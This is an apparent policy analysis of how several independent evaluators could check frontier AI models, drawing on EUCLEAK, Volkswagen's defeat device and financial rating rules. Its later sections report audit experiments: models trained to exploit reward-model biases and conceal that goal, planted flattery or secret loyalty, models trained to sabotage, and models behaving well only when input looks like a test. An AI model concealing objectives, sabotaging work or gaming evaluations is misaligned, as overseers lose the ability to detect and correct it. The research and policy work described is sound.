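Buyers often have trouble learning what happened to a certificate after someone finds a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues complain that certification bodies do not clearly explain why a certificate has ended, so a buyer cannot tell a routine expiry from a serious defect. They also read 25 certificate updates for products with a known vulnerability. In several, the vulnerability was dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasoning was left in an unpublished report.

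### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab revealed another flaw in Infineon's software. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, while the chips and the faulty part of the software went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of attack testing.

The flaw affects ECDSA, a method of signing data. For each signature, the chip generates a new secret number and calculates its inverse. The time needed to calculate the inverse depends on the number, and a probe held near the chip can measure that time from the chip's electromagnetic signal. Infineon disguised the number by first multiplying it by a random value, but that value was too small to hide it. Anyone who recovers the number for a single signature can calculate the permanent key.

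Roche used the attack on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. An attacker would need a few minutes with the device, about €10,000 of equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore advises people to keep using these devices, because they still protect against the much more common danger of fake login pages.

The laboratories knew how to look for this kind of leak and, according to Roche, could read Infineon's source code. Roche did not have the code and first had to find a similar chip on a cheap programmable card that would accept keys he chose. The project took two years, with long pauses, and at one point he gave up.

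The laboratories may have missed the flaw partly because other experts also thought the calculation was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that described the same algorithm as safe because nobody had published an attack on it. If the laboratories shared that belief, having a different laboratory repeat the evaluation would probably not have helped.

In April 2024, Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, to two manufacturers that used its chips, and to the German and French certification bodies. Infineon had a working patch by July and offered Roche a chip to check. He declined because he could not properly confirm the repair without the source code, and left that check to the evaluation laboratories. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. It had already cleared the German identity card.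 Most chips in use cannot receive new software, so they will keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

Other people can check Roche's work because he published his method. In late 2024, the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack, as Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*. The laboratories' evaluations are much harder to check because their detailed reports are confidential. Janovsky and colleagues add that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations.

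### Volkswagen: the car that recognised its test

A manufacturer needs *type approval* from one national authority before selling a new car model in the European Union, and that approval is valid in every member state. For years, the emissions part of the approval depended on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The United States approved cars separately but also tested them on rollers.

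Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays almost still. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

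In 2014, West Virginia University and a research organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from diesel cars on real roads. They found high levels from both older and newer Volkswagens, which used different exhaust-cleaning equipment, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. They could not tell the cause from the measurements, and it could have been a fault or unusual driving conditions. But the results gave the EPA and California's air regulator a reason to investigate, and they found the software responsible.

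The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. According to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015), the company had already admitted installing the software. Automotive Fleet reported in *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) that the accusation covered about 482,000 American cars. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million, most of them in Europe.

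American and European regulators had not relied on each other's approvals, but both missed the same deception because they tested the cars in laboratories, where the software could recognise the test. Separate approval still let the American agencies act on the road measurements without waiting for a European authority to reconsider its decision.

The EU has since changed both its tests and its supervision. New models have also had to pass an on-road emissions test since September 2017. Other countries used to depend mainly on the authority that had approved a car to correct its own mistake. Under Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, national authorities must check a minimum number of vehicles already on sale, including models that another country approved. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer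 up to €30,000 per vehicle.

The new powers would have achieved little against Volkswagen if other authorities had used them to repeat the same laboratory test on the same cars. A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise because traffic, hills and weather vary, but manufacturers also know its rules and could try to design for it.

### What the repeated tests added

Repeated evaluations add no evidence about a flaw in a blind spot they all share. If the 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips had been independent, each with a 90 per cent chance of missing EUCLEAK, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. All 80 did miss it, so either the evaluations were far from independent or each had almost no chance of finding the flaw.

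This calculation does not measure how good the laboratories are in general. EUCLEAK is famous because everyone missed it, so a calculation based on it was bound to make the laboratories look bad. Later evaluations may also have reused earlier work instead of repeating it. Flaws that a laboratory finds before a chip goes on sale may never become public. Švenda lists 26 publicly known attacks on secure hardware from 1996 to 2025, only two of which evaluation laboratories helped to discover, but he warns that the laboratories and manufacturers have probably found many others that they did not disclose.

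The three discoveries also depended on new methods to different degrees. The ROCA researchers compared keys from many manufacturers, and the West Virginia team tested the cars outside the laboratory. Roche used the same general kind of measurement as the laboratories, but could spend two years on one target without a client waiting to sell the product. To catch all three flaws, a regulator would therefore have needed to pay for more time as well as different methods.

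Outsiders also miss flaws. They took about 14 years to find EUCLEAK, and Švenda thinks that researchers who cannot see a chip's design have probably missed many problems. Nobody counts the projects that found nothing, so the successes people remember may make outsiders look more reliable than they are.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Investigators could look for the instructions that Volkswagen's engineers had written for recognising tests. But an AI model may have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no such instructions to find.

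The researchers could also check their results against a clear standard, since a key either can be broken or can't, and the law set a limit for nitrogen oxides. Once Nemec and colleagues knew the formula, they could identify a weak key in microseconds, with no false alarms in a million tests. Without an agreed specification for a safe AI model, a developer can more easily dispute an outsider's finding.

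Outside researchers also have less access to AI models. Anyone could buy an Infineon chip or a Volkswagen and study it without the manufacturer knowing. Researchers can test a released AI model through a customer account, but the developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can see their requests and close the account. Researchers might practise on a similar product, as Roche did, by using a model that anyone can download, but this would work only if the flaws carry over to the closed models.

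A developer running an AI model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, whereas owners of older YubiKeys have to buy new ones. But frequent changes make a certificate less useful. Patel warns that evaluating a fixed version at a single moment already fits poorly with products that change continuously, including those with AI components. Infineon's chips stayed the same long enough for a researcher to abandon the search, return to it and still find the flaw in products on sale. Researchers who took that long over a frontier model would have to check whether its successors still had the flaw.

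## Rules on who evaluates: number, choice, rotation and pay

About 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips missed the same flaw, so requiring more evaluators is not enough. Legislators must also decide what happens when evaluators disagree, how their work should differ, and who chooses and pays them.

### Combining several verdicts

If five independent evaluators each wrongly pass 10 per cent of flawed models and wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe ones, the shares of flawed models sold and safe models blocked depend heavily on how many passes the law requires before a model can go on sale.

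| Rule | Flawed models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator decides | 10% | 5% |
| One pass out of five is enough | 41% | Almost none |
| Three of five must pass it | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Four of five must pass it | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| All five must pass it | 0.001% | 23% |

If the evaluators' errors are independent, requiring all five to pass a model keeps out nearly every flawed one but also blocks almost a quarter of the safe ones, so developers would press hard for the rule's repeal. A majority rule would be much better under the same assumption, because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single evaluator. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, where errors are not independent, a majority of five cleared about 11 per cent of flawed models, compared with about 6 per cent if one objection could stop a model.

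A regulator learns little from the vote count when only one of five evaluators objects. Suppose one model in 50 has a serious flaw, with the same mix of easy and hard flaws, and evaluators still fail 5 per cent of safe models. The chance that the model is flawed is about 1 in 300 if one evaluator objects and about 1 in 640 if none does. A lone objection therefore roughly doubles a small risk, and a regulator that looked only at the count would usually be right to ignore it.

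But an evaluator that objects usually has evidence. If it got the model to attack a power company, it can share the transcript, and the other four can try the same requests. If the attack works for them too, the vote no longer matters. A regulator could therefore adopt an "explain every dissent" rule, which would let it overrule an objection only after publishing a reason that accounts for the evidence.

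On the figures above, 23 per cent of safe models would draw at least one objection, so officials would have to write many of these explanations and might start treating them as a formality. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should write the explanation, and the evaluator that objected should be able to reply in public. The rule works less well when an evaluator objects that a report has not ruled out a danger, as METR did in October 2026, because there is no attack for anyone to repeat.

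### How competition can increase false clearances

If developers can choose among evaluators and keep failures private, they need only one pass in practice. Then 41 per cent of flawed models will get through, even if all five evaluators are honest and competent.

The result is worse if evaluators differ in strictness. Suppose four of them miss 10 per cent of flawed models and the fifth misses half. The average miss rate is 18 per cent, which a regulator might find tolerable. But if every developer hires the fifth, half of all flawed models go on sale. The other four then lose business, which gives them a reason to become more lenient.

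A regulator can often stop developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator by making them register every evaluation before it starts, including those they later abandon. A failure would then stay on the model's record, and the next evaluator would have to explain any different result.

### What has to differ

A second evaluator adds most when it tends to find the flaws that the first one misses. Six differences could help, and a regulator could check each of them from records:

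| Difference | Example | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | One evaluator runs fixed tasks, while the other spends weeks attacking the model freely | Test plans filed in advance |
| Tools | They run the model with different software and grade answers in different ways | Software and grader versions in the test logs |
| Access | One sees the developer's internal records, while the other tests the finished product | Access agreements |
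| Data | They use separate test questions, written by different people | Lists of test sets and their authors |
| Staff | They share no employees or subcontractors | Staff and subcontractor lists |
| Funders | They do not depend on the same developer or donor | Accounts |

The evidence is strongest for methods, because the railway experiment measured how much a reader and a tester gained by working together. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on misses for staff and funders, so the evidence there is weakest. Changing tools may help less than it appears to, because leading AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Having people grade a sample of the answers would probably add more than replacing one AI grader with another.

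The federal proposals would already collect much of this information. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require applicants for an IVO licence to file a plan listing their benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods, and would require IVOs to report their funding sources. The successor bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would add subcontractors and the technical qualifications of staff. But the listed licence conditions apply to each applicant separately, so ten applicants with identical plans could all qualify.

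A rule requiring real differences might read as follows, with the fractions as illustrations:

1. Two evaluators must assess each covered model before release, and the regulator appoints both.
2. Before testing, each evaluator files its test plan, software, graders, staff, subcontractors, terms of access and sources of income for the past three years.
3. For each catastrophic risk, at least half of the second evaluator's tests must use tasks, software and graders that the first does not use.
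4. No person or subcontractor may work on both assessments, and no single developer or donor may supply more than a fifth of both evaluators' income.
5. One evaluator must have access to the developer's internal records. The other must test the product as customers will receive it, with its tools connected.
6. Neither evaluator may see the other's results until both have filed their reports.
7. If either reports a serious flaw, the regulator may clear the model only after both have checked a repair, or after publishing its reasons for rejecting the finding.

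An official could check most of these points without knowing how to test a model. But two evaluators can file very different plans and still miss the same flaws. Planted flaws could reveal this. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such cases in an evaluator's routine work, where feasible, so that the evaluator does not know when it is being checked.

Some of their other proposals could make evaluators more alike. They want a standards body to set approved testing methods, and research institutions to supply shared test materials. This would help keep out incompetent evaluators, but it could give the competent ones the same blind spots. One compromise would be to set a common minimum set of tests and reserve perhaps a third of each evaluator's time for its own methods.

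### Double ratings, joint audits and rotation

After the financial crisis, the EU required companies that seek ratings for structured debt to hire at least two agencies that work independently of each other. This rule would have changed little before 2008, since only 6 per cent of the tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample had a single rating. The issuer still chooses both agencies, and they may use similar models. The EU also made issuers of some repackaged securities change agencies every four years, but few of these securities have been issued since, so there is little evidence of whether this helps.

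France requires companies that publish group accounts to hire two separate audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign one opinion, so most of the accounts get one detailed examination and one review. Researchers have not settled whether this catches more errors than an audit by a single firm. An AI regulator could make the same compromise without noticing if it had one evaluator test a model for biological risks and another test it for cyberattacks, because each risk would still have only one evaluator.

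EU law also makes listed companies, banks and insurers change auditors, normally after ten years, though countries can allow longer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI evaluators, citing the British rules for listed companies. Rotation might have helped with PIP, whose auditors grew closer to the company over a decade. But a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and may miss things its predecessor would have noticed.

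A ten-year limit on an evaluator's term would be far too long for AI. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so one evaluator could assess about 60 models before it had to leave. Replacing one of two evaluators each year would bring in new people while keeping someone who knows the developer. But if the new evaluator uses the same tests, it will probably miss the same flaws.

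### Evaluators chosen by the developer

Developers choose their own auditors under the Illinois law and the White House accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), whose company sells AI audits, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The complaint is fair, although Schellman would benefit from stricter entry rules.

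A developer that chooses its own evaluator may give more access to one it trusts, and the two can start work without waiting for an official to match them. But the developer also decides whether to hire the evaluator again, which gives the evaluator a reason to please it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) predicts that auditors under the Illinois law will compete to cause developers the least trouble. Developers would still hire the IVOs under the draft Great American AI Act, but Bullock thinks it could prevent this problem because a federal agency could write and enforce rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules can stop an evaluator from owning shares in a developer, but the evaluator may still want the developer to rehire it.

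### Evaluators paid from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would not let developers choose their own evaluators. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, much as American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. The fund's administrator would ask qualified IVOs for proposals, reject any that were technically inadequate, and only then compare prices. If several proposals remained, it would rotate the work among those IVOs or choose one competitively. A developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

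The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work. It would pay nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures might tempt evaluators to exaggerate them. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily punish an evaluator for embarrassing a company.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary version, which AI companies might start through the Frontier Model Forum. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer in 2025. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up, but it would depend on companies continuing to pay after an embarrassing report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness, because Meta has to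 keep topping up the separate trust that holds the board's money.

A common fund also creates a new shared source of error, because one administrator chooses evaluators for every developer. If it prefers one style of testing, evaluators will test every model that way. Kalkar and colleagues' selection criteria include competence, security, capacity and conflicts of interest, but not whether an evaluator works differently from the last one. Adding that criterion would take little effort.

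### Licensed competition

Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the private regulators compete to find good ways to achieve them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the non-profit Fathom, supports a similar but voluntary model, in which developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster. Competition could also produce the variety of methods that a single government tester would lack.

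The government can revoke a bad verifier's licence only if it can tell which verifiers are bad. Suppose one model in 50 has a serious flaw and each verifier assesses 20 models a year. A good verifier that misses 10 per cent of flaws would clear a flawed model about once in 25 years, while a poor one that misses half would do so about once in five years. Some of those models would never cause a visible disaster, so the poor verifier could keep its licence for a long time. Testing verifiers on models with deliberately planted flaws would expose the poor one much sooner.

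The House draft would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act exempts an IVO that reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make, which sensibly protects evaluators that did their job. But the threat of revocation could also encourage evaluators to copy one another, because an evaluator looks incompetent if it alone misses a flaw. If they all miss it, the government can hardly revoke every licence without halting evaluation.

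### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has republished, proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk loses money, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. LawAI makes a related argument from fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, so the owner gains only part of the benefit. An insurer covering the whole street gains much more of it and so has a stronger reason to pay for fire safety.

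Insurance is least reliable for the disasters that frontier laws address. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears only 2 per cent of the loss. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base prices on, and some do not want to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

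CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. The backstop would make cover easier to sell but give insurers less reason to be strict. CSIS also recommends licensed IVOs, so even with insurance, someone would still have to decide who chooses them. If several insurers relied on the same IVO, they would share its mistakes.

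### Immunity for evaluators

The Great American AI Act draft would make IVOs "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited", according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The main argument for this, given by the software vendor Airia, is that protection from lawsuits would encourage more evaluators to enter the market. A small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of such a claim might drive away careful people without compensating many victims. Immunity could also make evaluators more willing to publish clear conclusions and admit mistakes, because plaintiffs could not use those statements to win damages from them.

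The main argument against legal immunity is that evaluators would lose a reason to be careful. The claims against TÜV gave other notified bodies that reason. Also, where state law lets a developer cite an audit in its own defence, someone harmed by a model could have a weaker case against the developer and, if evaluators were immune, no case against the evaluator.

The shield would not protect developers. Bullock thinks that in Illinois, the uncertain threat of being sued would eventually be the only thing discouraging developers from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. That threat would remain under the federal draft, and an IVO could also lose its licence.

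A narrower liability shield would probably be better. It could protect an evaluator that followed its filed plan and disclosed the limits of its work, but not one that skipped tests or ignored obvious warnings. A court could compare the plan with what the evaluator did. For ordinary negligence, the law could cap damages at an amount that evaluators can insure against.

### Romano's argument for different rules

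Several evaluators may still share a mistake if every country gives them the same rules. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that when countries adopt the same financial rule and it turns out to be wrong, the damage spreads far beyond one regulator's territory.

Romano's main example is the Basel rules on bank capital. Before the financial crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital for a $1,000 business loan and $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, but only $16 for $1,000 of investment-grade mortgage securities. The $40 needed for one mortgage could support $2,500 of the securities. This gave banks in many countries the same reason to buy the securities, and on average banks held more of them than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. Romano thinks that without that shared incentive, the crisis might have stayed largely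 within the United States.

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano proposed that a country wanting to depart from the Basel rules submit its alternative to other regulators for review. If they approved it, they would monitor the results and withdraw permission if the alternative increased the risk to the global system. Regulators could also learn which rules work by comparing countries, which is impossible when every country follows the same rules.

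The history does not prove that different rules would have contained the crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known failures, were not commercial banks. Romano also accepts that bankers often copy one another without encouragement from regulators, and that diversity has costs. But the argument requires only that common rules made banks' mistakes more alike, not that Basel caused the whole crisis. *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) likewise criticises the later Basel III rules for ignoring how similar large banks had become.

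Some shared rules are fairly harmless. Romano gives the example of a simple limit on total borrowing, which does not steer every bank towards the same assets. A shared form for reporting AI incidents would be similar, because it would make reports easier to compare without changing how anyone tests a model. A compulsory set of test questions is riskier, since developers will train their models to pass it and evaluators may stop looking for anything else. A country could use Romano's procedure to replace some of those questions with its own tests.

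Individual regulators may not want this variety. Romano points out that the financial system might be safer if each large bank held different assets, but no regulator could easily tell the public that it had made its own banks less diversified for the sake of the system. An AI regulator would have similar trouble justifying a decision to pass over the evaluator with the best reputation because other regulators already used it.

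### The costs of variety

Splitting scarce experts between two teams can make both worse, and one strong team can do better than two weaker ones that share a cause of error. So if a second evaluator would have to take staff from the first, a regulator should be more confident that the second will work differently. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would have GAO monitor whether the market has enough capacity.

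The largest developers could more easily pay for a second evaluation, because Koivula and Tlaie's levy would take only a small share of their spending. Smaller developers would find it harder, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models or to base fees on the developer's size.

A second evaluator also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Developers can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on company premises and computers, but both evaluators would then see the model through the same software and under the same restrictions. Letting one of them test the finished product from outside would preserve some difference between their testing conditions without giving that evaluator the model's files.

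Variety among regulators can also give developers more chances to find a lenient one. A country that wants investment might accept a weaker test and call it a different method, and its neighbours might follow to avoid losing business. Romano's review procedure could prevent this in principle, because other regulators could reject the change. For AI, they would need evidence that the new method finds as many serious flaws as the old one, or at least some that the old one misses.

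## Independent re-testing

A regulator can check one evaluator's finding by having a second body assess the same model independently. Such checks are rare. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Outsiders may have tested some of the models in the other 32 reports after release, but those reports contained only the developers' results.

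### Four ways to check a finding

A second body can read the first evaluator's report, rerun its tests, answer the same question by another method, or search the model for flaws without seeing the first result. Each check exposes different mistakes.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it usually leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence, risks nobody tested | Faults in the tests themselves |
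| Rerunning the tests | Coding mistakes, lucky results, the wrong version of the model | Sessions that are too short, tests the model recognises |
| Using another method | Faulty software, unreliable graders, narrow test questions | Dangers that nobody asked about |
| Searching blind | Influence from the first evaluator's view of where to look | Flaws beyond both bodies' access or skill |

In the five-country case, rerunning the two-hour sessions would probably only have made the regulators more confident in the wrong result. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026), on testing cryptographic software, recommends a rerun by someone who did not write the test program, but says that independently rewriting part of the program would be a stronger check. A rewrite could show whether the existing parts share a mistaken interpretation.

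*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gives a small example of the difference between repeating a test and using another method. Researchers planted flaws in models that predict patient outcomes, sealed the answer key, and had an AI system look for the flaws in three separate runs. All three runs missed a flaw that an ordinary script found. The flaw reversed the effect of one symptom on the predicted risk of death and changed the predictions for 18 per cent of patients.

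A search is blind only if the second body has not seen the first one's material, because background information can change what an auditor finds. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors try to make other AI models cheat on coding tasks. When the auditors could read records of how a model had behaved on a similar test, the model's cheating score rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. A short description of the similar test was enough to produce most of that rise. An evaluator who has read the first report may likewise get better at confirming the flaws it lists but no better at finding others.

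### The joint testing exercises

The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises, which are the nearest thing so far to several countries testing the same frontier model. The institutes wanted to compare methods, not to decide whether any model was safe.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
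| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, cybersecurity | Singapore, with partial reruns by Australia and Japan; UK for cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, plus two as graders | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages, cybersecurity | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office for cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, software differences explained the gap in mathematics scores but not the gap in reading scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that the same model scored 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had told the model to reason before answering. The three scores were all valid but measured different things. For a test of whether a model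 can help build a weapon, the highest score is usually the most useful, since a determined attacker will also try several ways of asking. A regulator that accepts a foreign score therefore needs to know how hard the evaluator tried to get a high score.

The second exercise showed that a finding can also depend on language. AI graders gave the models' answers fairly similar scores across languages, but people who spoke those languages disagreed with the graders in several cases, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). A country whose language the graders handle badly has good reason to check another country's finding, even though the model is the same everywhere.

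In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. In most languages the graders were more lenient than the reviewers because they overlooked inconsistencies in what the agents did. In the cybersecurity tests, the models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated their hacking ability. A regulator that saw only the final scores would not have known about either problem.

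In every language, the agents behaved safely at most about 57 per cent of the time. In an earlier exercise on conversations, the rate was about 99 per cent in some categories. The models and topics differed and the dataset was small, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the use of agents. Still, regulators should not assume that a model that is safe in conversation will be safe when it can use tools.

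The institutes have also begun to standardise their tests. In 2024 they used two software platforms and made many choices separately, and the resulting disagreements helped them find errors. For the 2025 cybersecurity tests, they agreed in advance on one platform and one set of instructions, which made reviewing the results faster. When Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, they again agreed on the agent's main features. Standardisation removes meaningless disagreements, but it also removes those that would expose a mistake in the shared set-up.

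In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first agreed guidance. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact versions of the model and test code, and check AI graders against human judgments. This would make reruns much easier. But the guidance covers only tests with automatic grading, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. A regulator deciding whether to recognise a foreign finding that a model is safe would need guidance on most of these.

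The guidance also advises evaluators to investigate when their early results differ substantially from scores published by the developer or others. This is sensible because a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the real one. But an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing. It should check its set-up just as carefully when the scores match.

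### Estimating what both evaluators missed

If two evaluators search a model for flaws separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the flaws the first one found. If it also found half of the flaws the first one missed, its 15 flaws are half of the total, which is about 30. Together the evaluators found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so they both missed about 5.

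This method is called capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that it has also served to estimate the number of faults in large software projects. If the evaluators find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

**N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

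The searches must be independent, which *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines to mean that one searcher finding an item does not change the other's chance of finding it. In animal capture studies, handling breaks this condition if it makes the animals shy or tame. A second evaluator breaks it by reading the first report. Concentrating on confirming the listed flaws increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while skipping them to save time reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

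Two evaluators who never communicate will still underestimate the number of flaws if both find the same ones hard to detect. For example, a model might have 100 flaws in the proportions used earlier, with 90 easy ones that each evaluator misses 10 per cent of the time and 10 hard ones that each misses 90 per cent of the time. On average, each evaluator finds 82 flaws, and both find 73 of the same ones. The formula gives 82 × 82 ÷ 73, or about 92 flaws. The evaluators have found 91 between them, so they would conclude that about one is left, even though nine remain.

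The size of the error depends on the covariance that also determines how often two evaluators miss the same flaw. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the chances that evaluators A and B find a given flaw, the estimate comes out at roughly the true number multiplied by:

**E[p_A] E[p_B] ÷ (E[p_A] E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B))**

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high, which is a safer error for a regulator to act on. In the earlier example, the two methods with opposite weaknesses would together find 95 of the 100 flaws, and the estimated total would be 109.

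Flaws that neither evaluator can find do not affect the estimate. If the model in the first example had 20 additional flaws of this kind, both lists would stay the same and the formula would still give 30, although the true total would be 50. More searching with the same methods would never correct this.

Chance matters too when the numbers are small. If the two lists had 7 flaws in common instead of 10, the estimate would be 43 flaws in total, with about 15 unseen. With 13 in common, it would be 23, with about one unseen. Evaluators may find only two or three serious flaws in a model, which is far too few for a useful estimate. They also have to agree on whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw. A regulator should still expect that many flaws remain if two competent searches hardly overlap, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that few flaws remain.

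### Planting flaws to test the evaluators

Planting a flaw in a model can reveal a blind spot that evaluators share, because whoever planted it knows what they should have found. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the *reward model*, an automated scorer that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. The team also trained it not to admit this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

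Access to training data seems to explain much of the difference between the teams' results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the data and that the team without them failed. Only one team lacked the samples, so its failure could also reflect skill or luck. But outside evaluators often have no training data either, so the result should worry regulators that rely on them.

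People who have learned the answer can't take the same test again, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the figure to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had used this test while developing the agents. The results also can't confirm that the human teams would succeed again.

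*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, and the best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped less than the best ways of questioning it from outside. More access may therefore add little if investigators don't know how to use it.

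The results also show that an evaluator's average score is a poor guide to what it would add as a second opinion. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. With the transcripts, it recognised models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised models with a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. A regulator that would probably reject the transcripts as part of its only method might therefore still want them as part of a second one.

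Another experiment shows that a second body can miss a saboteur if it reads only the summary of the first one's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but thousands of less serious problems obscured it. A human researcher who read the worst transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

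The researcher normally does this job in Anthropic's audits, so the test was fairly realistic in that respect. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and a model that behaved well whenever its input looked like a test would be much harder to catch. The two harmless models were important because without them an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every model.

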